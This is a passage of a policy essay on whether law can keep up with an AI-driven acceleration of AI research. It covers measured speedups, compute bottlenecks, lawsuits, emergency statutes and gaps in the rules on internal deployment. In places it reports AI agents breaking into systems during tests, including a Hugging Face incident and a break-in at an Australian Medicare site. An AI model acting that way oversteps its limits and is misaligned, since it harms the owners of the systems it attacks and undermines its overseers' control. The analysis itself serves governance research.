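Researchers usually combine the two exponents into one number, $r = \lambda/\beta$. Growth accelerates if $r$ is above 1. They estimate $r$ by comparing how fast a kind of software has improved with how much effort people put into it. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimates $r$ at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition. One estimate is below 1 and the other is above it, and both have wide margins of error. Companies also bought far more chips while they were hiring researchers, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from computing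 power.

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) simulated a company that had fully automated its AI research but could not get any more chips. They assumed a range for $r$ of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They gave the company a 60% chance of making more than three years of progress in less than a year, and a 20% chance of making more than ten. Even people who take the idea of an explosion seriously, then, thought a tenfold acceleration sustained for a year was improbable. The inputs were largely Davidson and Houlden's own judgments, so the percentages reflect informed opinion more than data.

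### Chips and experiments

The model measures research effort by the number of researchers, but AI researchers test most ideas by training AI models, which takes chips. If a company has a million automated researchers but no more chips than before, many of the researchers may spend their time waiting for experiments to run.

How much this matters depends on how well labour can substitute for chips. Let $E$ be research effort, $L$ the amount of research labour and $K$ the computing power available for experiments. If $E = \sqrt{KL}$, a hundred times the labour with the same computing power produces ten times the research. But if $E = 2KL/(K+L)$, and the company starts with $K$ and $L$ both equal to 1, adding researchers without adding computing power can never double research effort. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone is possible under the first formula, but under the second,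 progress would speed up somewhat and then be limited by the supply of chips.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a decade of data on staff and computing at four AI companies. In one version of their analysis, companies could easily replace chips with labour. In another, which allowed for experiments getting larger as frontier models grow, they could hardly do so. Whitfill and Wu had too little data to tell which version was right.

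People who doubt the bottleneck reply that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they choose more promising ones, test ideas on small models first, and catch mistakes before a long run starts. They can also make code more efficient, so the same chips do more. Chan and colleagues think preliminary evidence suggests that the loop could overcome both diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate, though they present this as a possibility to prepare for.

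### A century in a decade

In their 2025 paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse covered technology in general as well as AI. They argued that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, because the research effort AI can supply has been growing hundreds of times as fast as human research effort. That growth makes little difference to total research effort while AI's contribution is small, but once AI contributes as much as people do, the total starts to grow at close to AI's rate.

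"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025) describes a thought experiment in which the last century's inventions arrive ten times as fast. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. At ten times the speed, governments would have had about eight months between the two. The thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about thirty-one hours.

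Some institutions would speed up more than others. An agency might use AI to read ten thousand public comments in an afternoon, but the law may still require it to leave the comment period open for sixty days. AI could improve a treaty draft overnight, but ministers would still need time to approve it and persuade their parliaments. MacAskill and Moorhouse also reject leaving every hard problem to superintelligent advisers, because some decisions would come before those advisers existed and others need years of preparation.

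Predicting a century of progress in every field is a stronger claim than predicting rapid progress in AI research. Much of the broader progress would require factories, laboratories and clinical trials, so some writers expect AI's effects to spread slowly. A law on AI research would have to keep pace with that research, which would advance faster than other fields.

### What the companies report

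According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. No other figure attracted as much attention that year. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, notes that Anthropic released it with three measurements meant to show how fast AI is developing. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

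The share of work led by AI does not measure how much faster research went. If the AI-led 26% had taken no time and everything else had gone on as before, research would have run about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, if AI mostly led work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. The change in the share over five months is harder to dismiss than its level, but the company decided what counted as a task and who had led it.

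Other company figures have the same weakness. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that the figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey of Anthropic's staff that the company had used as evidence that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

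Experiments can avoid some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey, but the pilot covers a single task that suits AI well. It also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show how much either model speeds people up compared with using none.

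### METR at Anthropic

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigation lasted eleven weeks and occupied two or three METR employees. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

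The public estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that the company's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR put the speedup at about a factor of two, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

The result depends on the method and on which models the analyst can see. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices of method gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the factor fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's released models could plausibly argue that the company had made one large jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased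 models make that argument hard to maintain. A regulator who relied on public releases might therefore not notice an acceleration until months after it began.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and it found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press article, that Anthropic's staff described "signs of life" of AI making important contributions to training on its own, although AI could not yet do this reliably.

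Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders can examine the benchmark estimate, but not METR's reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration or its analysis of possible bottlenecks. In the feedback model, this missing information matters most for predicting whether a factor of two is likely to grow. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its power to redact, and to describe which conclusions depended on hidden evidence, so readers know where the gaps are.

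METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration under way. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets a further threshold, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much and automation plausibly explains the change. The company said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

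Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, also estimated how much more research labour a doubling of progress implies. Suppose software and training chips used to contribute equally to progress. For the total to double while chips grow at the old rate, software has to contribute about three times as much as before. If research depends equally on labour and on chips for experiments, as in $E = \sqrt{KL}$, tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times. She raises this to about ten for late 2026, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

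Legislatures have to keep up with the acceleration factor, which could be only two even with a tenfold gain in labour. But Cotra's calculation suggests that the factor could rise quickly, because human labour no longer limits the feedback loop much once AI multiplies researchers' work by ten. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year.

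In a rival explanation, the speedup does not compound. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread running since that year, answered METR's report by comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Nobody attributed that to AI agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later. Perhaps Anthropic was just later to get the same gain from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. If so, each company sped up once and would not necessarily do so again.

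This fits METR's finding that the factor was only 1.4 across all developers. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Epoch AI found that the 2024 acceleration coincided with several changes in training, and one of its four measures showed no acceleration. METR may have evidence against the rival explanation, but outsiders cannot check because of Anthropic's redactions.

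### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November, OpenAI published a different kind of measurement. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the piece of text that actually came next at position $i$, its loss over $N$ pieces is

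$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A perfect predictor would score zero. Developers value the measure because it keeps working after models have solved most benchmarks. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic had cited the same worry about competitors when it redacted METR's report.

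The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to their losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

That number doesn't measure how much AI as a whole has accelerated. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists this as a drawback, though it also publishes Anthropic's own curve in reply. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. The old rate was also unusually low, so any recovery produces a large ratio. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes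 that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became far more capable by other means.

The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation for the recovery that doesn't depend on help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and one of its founders described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Solving the pretraining problem and then applying the ideas that had accumulated would bend the curve in the same place. The data are also open to doubt, because the sample of code is small and OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces during the period. Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement.

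Broad capability indices did not show a comparable break for OpenAI. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, which could hide an improvement in pretraining. The loss curve is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply in 2026, but weak evidence about why. A legislature cannot use it to calculate how many months of ordinary progress now happen in one month.

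### Tests that a computer can grade

Nearly all these measurements come from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Salvaggio argues that this undermines the case for an explosion. Developers train models by having them attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforcing whatever produced the right answers, so scores on similar problems rise. Coding is checkable, and AI companies do a great deal of it, but Salvaggio denies that progress on checkable tasks implies progress in everything else a self-improving system would need.

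The best evidence Salvaggio cites is an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a leading conference, but not the papers themselves. The papers' authors then graded the agents' attempts. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they used feedback poorly and stuck with approaches that had plainly failed. Salvaggio compares a closed loop of such systems to a microphone held next to its own loudspeaker, which amplifies noise.

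METR has found similar weaknesses. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, which requires judgment, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap between benchmark extrapolations and AI's performance on real work, using what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's tasks. The benchmarks implied that by September the best models could complete tasks of almost 27 hours with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this was 133 times the length OpenAI observed and 177 times the length Google observed, so the observed lengths were roughly twelve and nine minutes. OpenAI's claim that its systems routinely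 finish tasks lasting days can also be true, because a system may often succeed at long, well-defined jobs and still fail more than one time in five on short, messy ones. Naam acknowledges objections, including that some of the work may have been impossible for anyone and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies.

These findings make a fully automatic loop look further off than the benchmarks suggest, but they are less reassuring about a loop that still includes people. Much of AI research is easy to check, for example by measuring whether a script runs faster or a model's loss falls. If AI took over that part while people chose the questions, progress could still accelerate several-fold before human judgment became the limit. METR's factor of two describes a company whose staff still make the important decisions.

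### Dates from expert surveys

Experts surveyed have tended to give much later dates than the companies do. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, if science continued without major disruption. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Salvaggio, predicts that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

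The researchers answered more than two years before the 2026 measurements appeared. The question also concerned AI much more capable than an intelligence explosion would require. AI could automate most AI research while it was still worse than a good lawyer or a good head teacher, and the explosion might then close the remaining gap. Legislators may therefore need a law on AI research before 2047.

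Forecasts of research speed have lately been too low. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent forecaster of AI progress, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He runs one of the companies concerned and was arguing for a slowdown, but METR's later estimate for Anthropic supports his claim about the speed and, less firmly, his claim about the cause.

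### From acceleration to legal time

Multiplying a legal delay by the acceleration factor gives the amount of progress made during that delay. The table uses METR's estimate of the factor across all developers, its estimate for Anthropic, and a hypothetical factor of ten.

| Legal delay | Factor of 1.4 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day review of a new model | 6 weeks | 2 months | 10 months |
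| Annual review of a threshold | 17 months | 2 years | 10 years |
| Statute that takes three years to write and apply | 4 years | 6 years | 30 years |

At the factors measured so far, law faces roughly the same problem as before, but worse. Six years' worth of progress while one statute is written is a serious lag, but the European Union's high-risk duties will have taken more than six calendar years to arrive, and nobody concluded from this that the EU could not legislate. At a factor of ten, a statute written over three years would be like one drafted in 1996 and first applied in 2026. The thirty-day review would hold up better, because an inspector who knew the previous model could hope to understand ten months of progress.

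The table assumes a constant factor, but in an explosion the factor would keep rising. If the first doubling lasts six months and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, software is improving $30/(30-t)$ times as fast after $t$ months as at the start. The factor reaches two after 15 months, five after 24 and ten after 27. If a legislature waited for a factor of two before introducing an eighteen-month bill, the factor would pass ten a year later, six months before the bill took effect. A thirty-day review that began when the factor reached ten would span about twelve months of ordinary progress instead of ten, because the pace would keep rising during the review.

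If each doubling instead took 1.25 times as long as the one before, the factor would fall to about two-thirds after a year. While a bill introduced at the start spent eighteen months becoming law, AI would advance only about as much as it would in thirteen months at the starting pace, even if AI did all the research.

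## 2025 and 2026: the case that law stays effective

A tenfold acceleration of AI research would make law ineffective only if law had to move as fast as the research. People who think law will stay effective give several reasons to doubt that it must. Organisations take years to adopt a new technology, so most of its effects come later. AI companies depend on staff, chips and electricity, which a state can regulate. Many existing laws already apply to these companies, and frightened legislators can pass a new statute in days.

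### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the argument about adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society as earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet did, through a series of steps that each take time. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build products with it. People decide whether to use the products and learn how. Finally, organisations rearrange their work, and sometimes governments rewrite laws, to make full use of them. Automating AI research directly speeds up only the first step, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole series to take decades.

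*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", so governments can worry less about the speed of research and concentrate on how people use the results. It notes that almost a year after OpenAI first offered reasoning models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. Hospitals and courts adopt AI more slowly still, for good reason. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. Law also slows adoption, because regulators must approve many medical devices before anyone can sell them. An agency that already supervises drugs or aircraft can decide how AI enters its field, however fast the models improve.

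A review on the legal site Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to regulation do not extend to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation. After another year of rapid progress, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called advanced AI transformative and expected it to keep improving quickly. They still thought that human and organisational change would set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may find promising drugs much sooner, but clinical trials take years. They would ask whether regulators could speed up the trials, rather than treat the delay as fixed, as defenders of the status quo would. On this view, institutions need to adapt and have time to do so.

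The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research soon produces superintelligence, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the wrong adopters. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users set the pace, and that the AI companies are among the boldest. They know how to use their own models, face little regulation, and do not have to persuade a customer. Anthropic says its staff went from pasting short pieces of a chatbot's code into their work in 2023 to using agents that hand hours of work to other agents by mid-2026. The usual delays between invention and use hardly apply when the same company invents, makes and uses the technology.

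The Hugging Face incident is a hard case for the adoption argument because the agents did their damage during a test, before any customer had adopted them. OpenAI had arguably deployed the agents by running them with tools and a route to the internet, but deployment in that sense takes an afternoon, which gives a legislature no time to respond. The same is true of the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare site while doing research for OpenAI.

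Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded part of this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they write that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. They had criminals in mind. They propose resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, wherever it comes from. A government could pay for security tests at hospitals, schools and power companies, reward people who report software flaws, and require firms that make synthetic DNA to check what their customers order. Some of these measures would also help against a company's runaway agent, because a well-defended computer is harder for both people and programs to break into. A legislature can enact these measures without knowing what next year's models will do.

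But resilience requires money, new laws and cooperation between agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is bad at all this because it has accumulated so many procedures and people who can block a decision. Slow adoption gives the government time to act, but they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing.

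Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI, where better design cannot remove them. Their new research group with Bommasani tests whether agents can carry out open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that the first agents wrote, and the group plans to repeat the tests regularly as models improve. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to the guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement.

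In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also signed a joint statement with writers of *AI 2027*. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* records their agreement that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. This suggests that a model can be dangerous before the public adopts it. The adoption argument therefore gives good reason to think that medical, employment and consumer law will have time to adjust, but much weaker reason for confidence in a law on AI research itself, such as a thirty-day wait before a new model helps to build the next one.

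### Chips, buildings and staff

A law on AI research would have to work inside the laboratory, and there the state has a more direct advantage. Software is easy to copy, but it needs computers, and training a frontier model needs an enormous number of them. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second at most, and developers typically achieve perhaps 40% of that in a long training run. The training therefore takes

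$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{15}} = 2.5 \times 10^{11} \text{ chip-seconds}$$

or about 7,900 years on a single chip. A hobbyist with eight chips would need about a thousand years. A company with 100,000 could finish in a month, but the chips and their cooling would draw roughly 150 megawatts, as much as more than 100,000 American homes. Newer chips are several times as fast, but a company that buys them usually trains larger models and uses just as much power. An inspector could find such a building from its electricity bill.

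A few firms supply the equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced chips used for AI, and Nvidia designs most of them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud computing market, according to *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, by Ali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. Ali regards this as a competition problem and compares it to the time when railways carried 90% of America's coal and governments responded by regulating their prices.

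The same concentration would help a government that wanted to slow AI research. It could order a few companies to stop their largest training runs. If one refused, the government could prosecute its directors, order the cloud provider to cut it off, or order the power company to disconnect the building. Enforcement would not require anyone to predict what a model will do or understand how it works, because a judge can tell whether a data centre is switched on without knowing either.

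Better algorithms would weaken this control. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, then after four years developers will need a sixty-fourth as much. About 1,600 chips could then do the work of 100,000 of the same chips today, and a government would have far more owners to watch. If progress were ten times faster, those four years of improvement would take less than five months. A compute limit that worked at the start of an intelligence explosion might therefore fail before the legislature's next session.

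Finished models are also much easier to hide than the equipment that trained them. Their weights fit on a few hard drives, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training it did. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize this when they compare AI with nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make or replace, yet governments still needed a treaty, a permanent inspectorate and decades of diplomacy to limit its spread. AI's main techniques are well known, rival states can match the best models within months, and models that anyone can download are also only months behind. A government that relied on keeping dangerous AI out of people's hands could lose control after a single discovery that made training cheap.

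That is a strong objection to a plan to deny an ability to everyone, because a government would have to find every copy. Slowing an intelligence explosion requires less, because the fastest research would happen where most of the chips are. Chan and colleagues assumed the use of a leading company's computers when they estimated that there could be millions of automated researchers. A thief with a stolen copy of the same model and a thousand chips could run only a tiny fraction of that number. A government could therefore leave small developers alone and still slow the fastest ones. It would gain only a delay, because small developers would keep improving, and faster progress in algorithms would shorten that delay.

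A government's hold also depends on its willingness to use it. According to the AI Futures Project, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in the summer of 2025. Officials who use a model every day may be reluctant to shut down the company that makes it. The US government also has less power over chips in other countries, including those that buyers obtained by evading American export controls.

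### Old laws and new lawsuits

A state needs legal authority before it can order a company to stop. On the most optimistic view, it often already has that authority under laws that don't mention AI. California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in is one of several attempts in 2026 to test this view. At the end of the year, most had not gone beyond accusations.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports their allegations that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. More than a dozen private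 suits over alleged harms were also pending. Courts have long dealt with companies that misdescribe dangerous products, so a judge could decide much of this without a new statute. But the suits concern harm to users, and OpenAI could lose all of them without having to slow its research.

On 12 November, four non-profit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists recursive self-improvement among five allegedly unlawful practices. The lawsuit is a direct attempt to use general law against an intelligence explosion.

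The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff sue over a violation of another law and ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct. A private plaintiff must first show that it lost money or property because of the practice. Presumably to meet this requirement, the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In 2023, California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet the requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission.

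The groups still have to show why the research is illegal. They point to cyberattacks by AI systems and to the companies' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Swenson reports that the groups accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, including computer systems. That description fits a break-in much better than an ordinary training run that harmed nobody. A judge may also think that a legislature should decide whether to stop an entire industry. By mid-November no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

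The groups could also ask for a preliminary injunction, which would apply until the final judgment. A California judge would weigh how likely they are to win and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. The injunction would be easier to justify against a company whose agents were attacking hospitals than against one whose research may lead to harm later.

Money can also change a company's behaviour, and companies can owe a lot of it under old laws such as copyright. Authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books. In June 2025, a federal judge held that training on the books was lawful but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) counted 142 US copyright cases over AI training by September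 2026. Butterick is a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight of them. The Anthropic case took about a year, much less time than the European high-risk rules, but it did not slow AI research. The judge had allowed the training, and the payment concerned how the company had obtained the books.

Two of the year's most closely watched rulings came from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that Anthropic challenged two designations made under different laws, with opposite results. In August, a federal court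 in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

This is good evidence that a leading AI company remains subject to law. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, where it could win or lose. But the government was using its power to resist limits on how it used AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite the designation as a worrying example of state control over AI. A state strong enough to stop an AI company may have purposes other than public safety. If law stays effective through an intelligence explosion, much will depend on who directs it and whether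 judges can restrain them.

### Statutes passed in days

If existing law proves inadequate, legislatures can pass new laws, sometimes very quickly, as American legislators did in two banking crises.

| Step | 1933 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| The crisis becomes acute | Early March: almost every state has closed its banks or limited withdrawals | 15 September: the investment bank Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy |
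| The government acts | 6 March: President Roosevelt closes all the country's banks | 20 September: the Treasury asks Congress for $700 billion |
| Congress votes | 9 March: both houses pass the Emergency Banking Act | 29 September: the House rejects the bill; 1 October: the Senate passes a new version; 3 October: the House agrees |
| The president signs | 9 March | 3 October |
| Longer-term reform becomes law | 16 June 1933: the Banking Act | 21 July 2010: the Dodd-Frank Act |

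Even if progress sped up tenfold, the thirteen days between the Treasury's request and the president's signature in 2008 would contain only about four months of progress at the earlier pace. A statute passed in a single day would hardly lag. Lawmaking this fast could keep up with an intelligence explosion if Congress were willing to use it.

Both crises were obvious to the public. In 1933, people could see the queues outside their banks. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that an intelligence explosion might at first be visible only to the staff of one company. The break-ins of 2026 were visible, but Congress had still not regulated frontier AI when the non-profits sued in November. Congress would be more likely to act after a disaster that hurt many people, but an explosion might not begin with one.

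Officials also had much of the work ready. In 1933, most members of the House voted on the bill without having seen a copy, after at most forty minutes of debate. Officials left over from the previous administration had helped to prepare it, and it retroactively approved what Roosevelt had done under a 1917 wartime law. In April 2008, five months before Lehman failed, Treasury staff outlined a rescue in a paper called "Break the Glass". Legislators could draft an emergency AI law in the same way, and this is the easiest condition to meet in advance.

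A majority was harder to find in 2008 than in 1933, when Roosevelt's party had large majorities in both houses. The House first rejected the bank rescue by 228 votes to 205. The Dow Jones fell by 7% that day, and four days later the House passed a revised bill by 263 to 171. Events changed some votes, and so did the revisions, which included new tax breaks. For AI, the November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027, and Swenson reports that they stress the need for regulation. An ordinary bill would still need the signature of President Trump, who has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves. The companies may also be richer and more useful to the government by the time of a crisis, so it would take more fear to pass a law over their opposition.

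Existing institutions also made the emergency laws workable. Roosevelt could close the banks with one order, but the government then had to decide which ones were sound enough to reopen. It already had examiners who knew how to read a bank's books, and the first banks reopened on 13 March, a week after the closure. Congress could just as quickly order AI companies to stop their largest training runs. Deciding when they could safely resume would take longer, because a model's good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Legislators might hesitate to order a pause if they could not see how it would end. A government could reduce this problem by hiring and training AI examiners before a crisis.

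Emergency powers can also last too long or reach too far. The journalist Derek Thompson admires Narayanan and Kapoor's work on the economy but thinks AI's unforeseen abilities may justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the American government once restricted encryption software for fear that criminals would use it, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later presidents undid most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. A hasty ban on AI research could likewise prevent unforeseen useful work.

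Congress guarded against some of this in 2008. The Treasury's three-page first draft would have stopped courts from reviewing the department's decisions. Congress removed that clause, added oversight, and made the power to buy new assets expire within two years. Congress also left the Treasury free to change its plan. Officials had asked for money to buy bad mortgages, but eleven days after the president signed the bill, they announced that they would buy shares in banks instead. An emergency AI law would need the same flexibility, since officials could hardly return to Congress for each new model, but its powers would need to expire sooner. If AI progress were ten times faster, two years would bring as much of it as twenty years had before, and officials could end up using their powers on systems that Congress had never considered.

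## 2025 and 2026: the case that law fails as an explosion nears

The emergency laws of 1933 and 2008 worked because officials could see the crisis, wanted to end it, and could repair much of the damage with money. An intelligence explosion might meet none of those conditions. It could begin inside a company that no inspector visits, in a country whose government wants the company to hurry, and the harm could be more than anyone could pay for. Companies could also use AI to find gaps in the laws that apply to them. Speed makes all of these problems worse but does not cause all of them.

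### Work that outsiders don't see

In an intelligence explosion, models deployed internally would do most of the research before the public could use them. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined how the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a 2025 federal bill treat internal deployment. They argue that these laws borrow an assumption from ordinary product regulation, that danger begins when a company sells what it has developed. A model that does AI research is already in use while the company is still developing it. It may also be more dangerous than the public version, because companies internally use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let them change the company's code or start training runs.

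It is often unclear when the laws apply to this work. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Kwon and Casper think the European Act may cover a model once its developer builds it into a system for its own use. No court has tested that reading, and the Act's preamble makes an exception for some purely internal processes. The federal bill would let officials demand a model's code and weights, but it would forbid only the release of a model that did not comply, so it would do little to constrain a company that never released the model.

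Internal models also change gradually, with no clear moment for a regulator to examine them. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it a little more each day and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, but each change was small, and the company decides which changes are large enough to report. The state receives a quarterly summary without the underlying test results and cannot check it independently.

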